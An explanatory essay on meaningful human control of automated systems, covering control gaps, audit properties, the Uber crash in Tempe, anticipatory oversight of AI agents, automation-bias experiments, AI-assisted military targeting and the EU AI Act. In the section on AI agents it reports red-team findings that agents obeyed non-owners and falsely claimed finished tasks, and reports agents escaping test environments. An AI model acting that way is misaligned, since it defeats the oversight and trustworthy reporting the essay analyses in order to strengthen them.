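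### Control gaps

According to Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the real problem is instead what they call a control gap. This gap exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. By "moral control" they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is close to what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control.

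Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much moral control is enough by comparing two drivers who cause accidents. One is drunk, and the other is sober but has the sun in her eyes. Only the drunk driver had exposed other people to an unacceptable risk before the accident. An agent has a control gap if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable for that type of agent, so a machine can have a control gap for years without causing an accident. The standard may be stricter for a machine than for a person, since we forgive some human weaknesses that an engineer could have designed out of a machine.

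The people who design, build and regulate machines have a duty to close these gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do so. Engineers could make the machine a genuine moral agent, which may not be possible. They could give its operators meaningful human control. They could add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. Or regulators could restrict where and how people use the machine, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

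Meaningful human control is therefore only one remedy among several, and its purpose is to reduce risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also expect it to let operators intervene and prevent accidents, so their version includes a power to intervene that guidance control leaves out. This seems sensible for the partly autonomous machines they have in mind, which respond poorly to moral reasons.

However, their theory does not explain what is wrong with the flood barrier, an example they do not discuss. If the barrier is as good as described, its risk is acceptable and it has no control gap. It has no responsibility gap either, because the engineers can answer for it. Proponents of the theory could reply that sealing any real machine in this way is too risky, since it might have undiscovered faults. That is a good reply, but it repeats the insurance argument, and it gives the voters no grounds for complaint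 if the barrier works perfectly and overrules them.

### Responsibility without control

People can be responsible for something they cannot control. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest may lose control of it within minutes, but they are still responsible for the damage because they chose to light it. The same can be true of someone who releases a machine. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), Porter argues that people who delegate tasks to autonomous systems can remain responsible even after their control and knowledge have lapsed.

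Defenders of the tracking and tracing conditions can accept this. Tracing is meant to connect a harm with an earlier choice, as it does for the drunk driver, and the campers did control the decision to light the fire. But then finding somebody responsible for a machine does not show that anybody controls it now, since the engineers are fully responsible for the flood barrier even though they can do nothing about it.

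Being able to stop a machine also doesn't always make someone responsible for it. An operator with a working off switch might still have an excuse if the manufacturer hid the fault that caused the accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a person is to blame only if they are a moral agent, caused the harm, and knew that it was wrong or were in a position to know. An off switch doesn't give the operator that knowledge. If the manufacturer is to blame, there is no responsibility gap, but that is not because the operator had control.

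Control and responsibility are still closely connected. People who understand a machine and can correct it can usually be fairly blamed if they fail to do so, and knowing this gives them a reason to be careful. In a footnote, Veluwenkamp suggests that meaningful human control would matter even if there were no responsibility gaps, because it should ensure that the *correct* person has the control that responsibility requires. In these terms, the complaint about the barrier is that the engineers made a permanent choice for the whole country that arguably belonged to its government and voters.

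"Human" could refer to a machine's designers, its operators, the people it affects or the government that regulates it, and each may have a different amount of control over different things. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can exert control over military AI in various ways, and that policies to reduce its risks need a careful taxonomy of those ways. The right arrangement depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent floods, the engineers' control over the design may be all the country needs. If it is to have somebody to blame, a document naming the engineers might be enough. If it is to let people decide what happens to their river, the country needs a way to change the barrier's instructions.

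In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand describe a "paradox of control", in which people use technology to control more of the world and create new risks that they can hardly control. The barrier is an example, because the engineers removed the off switch to keep the wrong people from controlling the system, and now nobody can control it. They could have protected it less drastically, for instance by requiring parliament, a court and the engineers to agree before anybody changed its instructions. This would be slower than a switch and easier to attack than a sealed machine, but the voters would have a way to get the harbour decision changed.

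## How can the conditions be checked in a car or an AI agent?

An auditor can check the tracking and tracing conditions by looking for four properties that any system meeting them must have. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at TU Delft proposed these properties in *Meaningful human control*. This check works fairly well for a self-driving car, because investigators can compare what the car did with what people planned for it. The properties are much harder to establish for an AI agent that works for hours towards a loosely described goal.

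### Four properties

- The system has an explicit domain of situations in which it may morally operate, and the machine stays within it.
- The people and the machine have compatible models of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
- Nobody has more responsibility than authority over the system, or more authority than ability to use it.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

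Carmakers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads, speeds and weather that a car's software can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, such as one that would stop a car from refusing to take the gambler to the casino. People know from common sense not to injure anyone with a hammer, but common sense is less help with a program that scores recorded job interviews by the applicants' faces, words and tone of voice. The employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while the applicants want a say in how they present themselves, so somebody has to write down which aims the program must respect.

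An auditor would ask to see that document and the mechanism that makes the machine comply with it. Some aircraft, for example, have software that blocks pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. Moral limits are harder to program because people disagree about them and cannot easily express them in numbers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the machine, to decide when the system may depart from its limits and whether anyone should use it at all.

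Compatible models matter because a mismatch can leave nobody in charge. For example, a driver may believe the car is steering while the car's software operates as if the driver is. Designers also make assumptions about how people will behave, and an auditor can test these against what people do.

The property about responsibility, authority and ability rules out blaming people for things they could not affect. Ability includes having enough time and the right tools. If a car warns its driver of a danger at the last second, the driver has the authority to take over but not the ability. A manager who approves a hiring program's recommendations without assessing any applicants also has only formal authority.

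Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want the responsible people to be able to influence the system throughout its operation. Tracking and tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worded them, don't require this. The flood barrier that nobody can stop after the first day seems to meet both conditions, but it would fail an audit for continued human influence.

People have to be able to trace the links between a system's actions and human decisions in both directions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision about a system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it. The decisions that led to an accident should be easy to find afterwards, so people have to log them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be stricter than the original tracing condition, because it requires understanding from everyone who makes such decisions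 rather than from at least one person.

Like tracking and tracing, the four properties are necessary but not sufficient, so an auditor can fail a system that completely lacks one of them but cannot certify a system because it has all four. Systems can also have each property in different degrees, and there is no fixed threshold because how much is enough depends on the use.

### Whom to question

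The auditor also needs to know which people to look at. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) criticises an earlier framework for weapons for considering only the operator. Calvert's own framework maps everyone who can influence a machine by how close they are to its operation. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. The manufacturer, those who train the user, and the other people and objects the machine encounters are around them. Government, regulators and society are furthest out.

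The auditor fills in this map in five steps:

1. Identify the parts of the system, from the machine itself to the bodies that regulate it.
2. Work out who controls the machine directly and whether they are able to.
3. Work out who influences it from further away, for example by designing it or making rules for it.
4. Follow the chain of control from each of these people to the machine, checking what they know and what backup exists if they fail.
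5. Examine whether the machine acts on people's reasons and intentions.

Calvert adds two things that the philosophical account lacks or leaves vague. One is redundancy, a backup for when a person or component fails. The other is a way for the system to improve through software updates, training or experience.

The last step is the weakest. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because somebody has to define the relevant reasons and validate them for each system. An auditor following the framework might interview the people who programmed a car's brakes, but would have to test the car to find out whether it will brake for a child.

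### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

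| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay where she was. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane. |
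| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking. |
| 0.2 | The pause ended. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel. |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software did not brake hard, and the car hit the woman at 39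 miles per hour.

This was a failure of tracking, because everybody involved had a reason not to kill the woman in front of the car, and that reason had almost no effect on how the car drove. The car had begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn, but it did not slow for her until the last fifth of a second.

The four properties help to explain why. Uber's domain for its tests in Tempe was limited to mapped routes, excluded motorways and heavy rain or snow, and capped speed at 45 miles per hour. The car was within these limits when it hit her. None of them concerned the people it might meet, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A *moral* domain would have had to specify whether a car that did not anticipate jaywalkers should drive at 45 miles per hour on a city road at night. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept to a one-mile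 loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum of 25 miles per hour.

The operators and the software also had incompatible models of the street. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but did not design its software to account for them. The software depended on the operator watching the road, but could not detect that she wasn't.

Responsibility, authority and ability are harder to judge in this case. The operator had the authority to take over, because she could brake or steer at any moment. She also had the time, since the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. However, she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

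Uber had made the operator's task harder and her mistakes more dangerous. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, as the next section explains. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off during tests, because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to below 10 miles per hour in the others.

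The crash was easier to trace to human decisions afterward than to foresee when those decisions were made. Recordings showed investigators what the software had done and where the operator had been looking, although their report took 20 months. But the people who made the earlier decisions had little help in seeing their combined effect. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. The division had technical reasons for switching off the Volvo's automatic braking and for the pause, and an operational reason for removing the second operator. Together, these decisions left one person as the main protection for anyone crossing the road.

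An auditor in 2017 could have found the problem with jaywalkers by comparing the operators' training with the software's specification, although without hindsight the auditor would not have known which of Uber's many design choices to worry about. The problem could also have been fixed. Uber later changed the software to expect jaywalkers and to remember where an object had been, and in Uber's simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

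### How the operator came to bear the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign blame, but people who read only the probable cause may blame the operator alone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

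It was fair to blame her, because she knew the rule against using a phone and broke it to watch television. But her guilt does not clear anyone else. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. So the company knew that operators were getting distracted, and during the same period it removed their colleagues from the passenger seat.

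Liu and Xu connect accountability to whether people can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. The operator could not have proved this, and Uber probably could not have either. But her failure came last and was on video, while Uber's were spread over months of ordinary business decisions. Without a good record of such decisions, investigators will tend to hold the person nearest to the machine responsible.

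The original tracing condition does not correct for this. The operator had completed three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She could arguably understand both the car and her own responsibility for it. If so, she alone was enough for Uber to meet the condition, however little its managers understood. The stricter version from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues is better here because it also applies to whoever removed the second operator and whoever let the software switch off the Volvo's brakes.

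Arizona's rules required much less than either version. When Uber began testing there, the only rule on how a self-driving car should operate was that somebody, inside or outside the car, should direct its movement if necessary. Uber could satisfy this by putting a person in the driver's seat, whether or not that person was watching the road.

### What changes with AI agents

Uber's car drove set routes and could do only a few things. An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out, for example by writing programs, sending emails or giving tasks to other software. Agents can also work for much longer than anyone would want to watch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and has found that the tasks models can complete are rapidly getting longer.

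All four properties are harder to achieve with an AI agent. Nobody can list every situation that might arise when an agent "handles my correspondence", so its moral domain will have gaps. Its developers did not specify most of its behaviour step by step, so its user may have a poor idea of what it will do. The user has the authority to stop it at any point, but may not have the ability to notice when they should. A log may show every action the agent took without showing which human decision accounts for any of them.

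Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with the agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so she might as well do the work herself if she has to approve each one, but she may find out about problems too late if she only reads summaries. Suppose the agent turns down a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to that pattern, even though no single refusal looked wrong.

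On the proximal–distal scale, the agent responded to the reasons closest to each action but missed her more general commitment to her students. A person who checked the agent's actions one at a time would also miss that commitment.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people should exercise much of their control before the agent starts, which they call anticipatory oversight. The research leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out four things:

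- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first when they conflict;
- what it may and may not do, and with which data and people;
- the values and commitments it should consider when the rules do not settle a case;
- the circumstances in which it must stop and ask her.

The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, she reads the records of what it did, looks for patterns such as the missing students, and revises the agenda. People who manage other people also set goals in advance and assess the results, but they can rely on a colleague's professional training and ask whether the colleague sees why something matters. With an agent, she has to put much more of this in writing.

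The agenda is meant to satisfy the tracking condition, so if she changes it, the agent's behaviour should change too. It should consist of reasons that other reasons can override, not fixed rules. For example, the agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Training has to make the agent respond to such reasons, and technical barriers have to limit what it can do if the training fails.

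Baum and colleagues rebuild the tracing condition around strict moral answerability, an idea from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who is also a co-author of the paper. A person who is answerable for a harm owes the people affected an explanation of her reasons. This answerability is strict because she owes the explanation even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose the agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. The research leader may have a complete excuse and deserve no blame, but the collaborator can still demand an explanation from her.

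The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and she had none when the draft got out. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she set up the agent and could take precautions against that kind of harm.

The proposal also helps divide responsibility between the user and the supplier. If the research leader left her students out of the agenda, or never read the records, she has to answer for the result and may be to blame. If she wrote a good agenda and the agent did not follow it, the company that supplied the agent has to answer for the result. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, so neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

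### Does anticipatory oversight work?

Baum and colleagues' proposal requires that the user can express the agenda as reasons, that she can compare the agent's record with it, and that her revisions reliably change what the agent does. They conclude that current agents do not seem to meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They cite, among other studies, *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported finishing a task when they had not. Baum and colleagues think people should wait before using a high-risk agent that cannot meet the requirements.

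The false reports are especially damaging to the proposal, because inspection is how the user learns what to change. If the agent writes the record, the user may find that it matches her agenda even when the agent's actions did not. The record would have to come from something the agent cannot alter, such as the mail server's log. Even then, the log would show only what the agent did, and the user would need other evidence of why.

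Learning from inspection also works better for some mistakes than for others. The research leader can apologise to the students and see them next week, but she cannot make a confidential manuscript secret again. For harms she cannot undo, the instructions about when to stop and ask have to be right the first time, but the proposal accepts that she cannot foresee everything. Denying the agent any access to the manuscripts would be safer but would make it less useful.

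Strict answerability is a weaker requirement than the tracing condition in one way. Tracing requires someone able to understand what the system can do, whereas a person could owe an explanation for an agent that nobody understands. Baum and colleagues reply that the person must not deploy an agent she cannot genuinely oversee. This is a good reply, but it makes her control depend on real oversight, since being answerable does not give her control by itself. Baum and colleagues warn that the agenda and the inspections could become a ritual that satisfies regulators without affecting what the agent does.

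The account also covers only a single person in charge of one or more agents. It does not yet cover groups of agents that negotiate with one another, or institutional users. It would therefore not cover a company in Uber's position, and a company's decisions are often the hardest to trace to any person.

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had got out of test environments, as Reuters reported in December. Tracking failed if the agents kept pursuing their tasks without responding to the developers' reasons for keeping them inside. Whether tracing also failed depends on what the staff could have known. If they understood that an agent might get out and ran the test anyway, they met the tracing condition, like the commander who launches the older munition and hopes for the best. If nobody could have known what the agent was capable of, both conditions failed. A company that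 tests its own agent is both the supplier and the user, so it can't pass these questions on to anyone else.

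## How well do people supervise automated systems in practice?

People supervise automated systems unreliably. They correct some of a machine's mistakes, but they also accept wrong advice on questions they would have got right alone, and they tend to check less when they have more to check. Wrong advice misleads people in a few per cent of cases in some experiments and in most cases in others, so how well people supervise depends a lot on who they are and how they work.

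Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm, which was the risk in Tempe when Uber's operator looked at her phone. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Overruling the machine more often therefore does not necessarily make someone a better supervisor.

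### What people do with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", a source described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

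Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But switching is not always a mistake, because people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice, and the average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who supervises an AI badly.

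The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring supervision. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

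Military training may explain the difference, though the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, but the estimate accounts for this. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust, but the number of trials suggests that the figure includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

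Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

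A short course on AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate an AI's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of the other half. The loss was presumably larger on the three cases with errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

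Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

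These rates are not directly comparable, because the 7% includes cases in which the AI was right. The timing of the AI's answer may matter in practice, though. The pathologists and the people identifying aircraft committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image.

Motivation matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on questions that did not affect them, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks similar to their real jobs. The radiologists showed that experts can also be biased, but no patient's health depended on their answers. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care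 transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot, though this does not show that they would have caught its mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably. This is worrying because on many approval screens, accepting takes a single click while declining involves writing a reason.

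All these experiments had a right answer, but a supervisor who is supposed to prevent discrimination has a harder job, because a single decision rarely looks discriminatory. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals were free to reject the advice, but they followed it in 55% of cases whichever AI it came from, and their rejections did not filter out the bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports from interviews that professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

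### When a person adds something

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 allowed this second comparison.

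Much depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points to an earlier analysis by the same researchers, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. It found that a person and a machine together outperformed either alone when the person was better, but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model benefited little from it, scoring 76% against 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

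People can contribute even when the machine is better on average, if they have knowledge it lacks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI teammates. People working alone got little more than a third right. The teams got 82% right, while picking the best AI answer every time would have scored about 75%. People gave an answer that differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time, so they seem to have helped by overruling the machines rarely and at the right moments. They also sometimes gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one.

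This weakens the argument that human supervision improves accuracy, because AI models now match or beat skilled people at more and more tasks. On those tasks, a typical supervisor may lower the average quality of decisions. But a supervisor who makes many small mistakes could still be well worth having if they stop one disastrous order, and experiments with a few dozen routine cases can hardly measure that. People may also want a person to decide because they want to govern themselves, as with the flood barrier, but then they should admit that they are giving up some accuracy.

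### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Experiments usually give people a fixed number of cases to check, but in a workplace AI also increases the number of cases. Software companies provide the best records of the effects of this increase. A colleague normally reviews each change before a programmer adds it to a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had nearly doubled it, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

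The number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to look at. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the rest of the human reviews were approvals without comment. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

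Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. This may be partly because much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or because the AI reviewers were good at it. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a security hole or a badly organised program may go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues accept that their measure misses such defects, and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. We therefore can't tell from their study whether supervision still worked, but it does show that a company can lose much of its supervision without the figures it watches getting worse.

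*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For the heaviest users of automation, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

A similar rise in volume is far more dangerous in an army, which can't undo an air strike the way a software team can usually undo a bad change.

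### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publication +972 Magazine (2024) reported on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials. Fortune (2024) said the Israeli army used Lavender to identify targets for assassination.

According to Longreads' (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender marked tens of thousands of people, and early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen somebody or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also reported the magazine's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

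The Inquirer also published the army's reply that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. The army confirmed that intelligence officers used AI. Both sides therefore agree that AI helped to select targets and that people formally approved the strikes. The 20-second and 10% figures, and the claim that there was no duty to check, come from anonymous sources. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

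The army's reply does not settle the matter, because a system can be advisory even if the person it advises approves everything. If the 20-second account is true, the officer was in much the same position as the person who fires whenever a light bulb goes on, since a target's sex is almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter. The correction by Kahn and colleagues is not reassuring either. If commanders had decided to accept a certain rate of error, officers who approved the targets quickly were following policy, so the responsibility would lie with the commanders, and more training in automation bias would not have changed what the officers did.

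### Targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. The Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that the Washington Post partly credited AI for the first day's total.

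Reports that a language model recommended targets are less certain. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, spoke only of a "variety of advanced AI tools", and Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as a combination of computer vision, machine learning and data integration. The type of software matters less for judging human control than what people did with its output, and the public knows little about that.

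A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't work out from that how long anybody had to decide, since many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence, and that this made meaningful human control over the targets harder to ensure.

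On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to O'Connor, US officials have confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved. Reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so AI's role remains an allegation. Outdated intelligence could have misled human planners just as easily, and anyone who ignored a warning would have a reason to blame the software.

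Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often results from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error. Kahn and colleagues note that, before the war, one American army corps used Maven to match the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This weakens Ekelhof's argument that control lies in a long process involving many people, because a smaller team is less likely to include someone who knows that a building has become a school.

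AI may also spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked for this effect in the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence of it. Civilian harm increased after the Americans introduced the system, though this does not prove that the system was the cause.

### What European law asks of a supervisor

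Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains how the Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard the system's output or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence.

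These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the provision on automation bias will achieve much. Only the provider has to make people aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload and lack of training. A provider might just add a warning to the manual. The doctors in Pakistan had far more than a warning, and wrong advice still misled them. The duty is also hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer relied too much on a machine requires knowing what the right decision was, and people may never agree on that in hiring or asylum cases. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards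 under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and want deployers to be accountable as well as providers. The UN's draft text on autonomous weapons was somewhat more practical in that it asked states for measures to detect and correct automation bias.

### Does a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, and compared them with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that such policies can do harm by giving a false sense of security, since an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. They also shift the blame for the algorithm's mistakes from the agency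 and the vendor to the front-line worker who failed to catch them.

Green proposed putting the burden of justification on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

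In the experiment with hiring and lending decisions, human reviewers did not prevent discrimination, yet an employer could have cited them as a safeguard against it. This supports Green's argument, as does the aftermath of the Tempe crash, in which the operator faced prosecution and Uber did not. But the evidence that people supervise automated systems poorly is too mixed to fully support him. The cadets resisted wrong advice most of the time, and people with AI teammates did better than the AI alone, so an agency might argue that its own reviewers are just as capable.

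Defenders of the rules can also argue that accuracy was never their only purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people keep the power to decide. An applicant who is refused a job or a loan can then at least ask a person for the reasons. This is a fair reply if that person really makes the decision. But if they approve whatever appears on the screen, the machine is in effect deciding, and the person will just be passing on reasons the machine generated.

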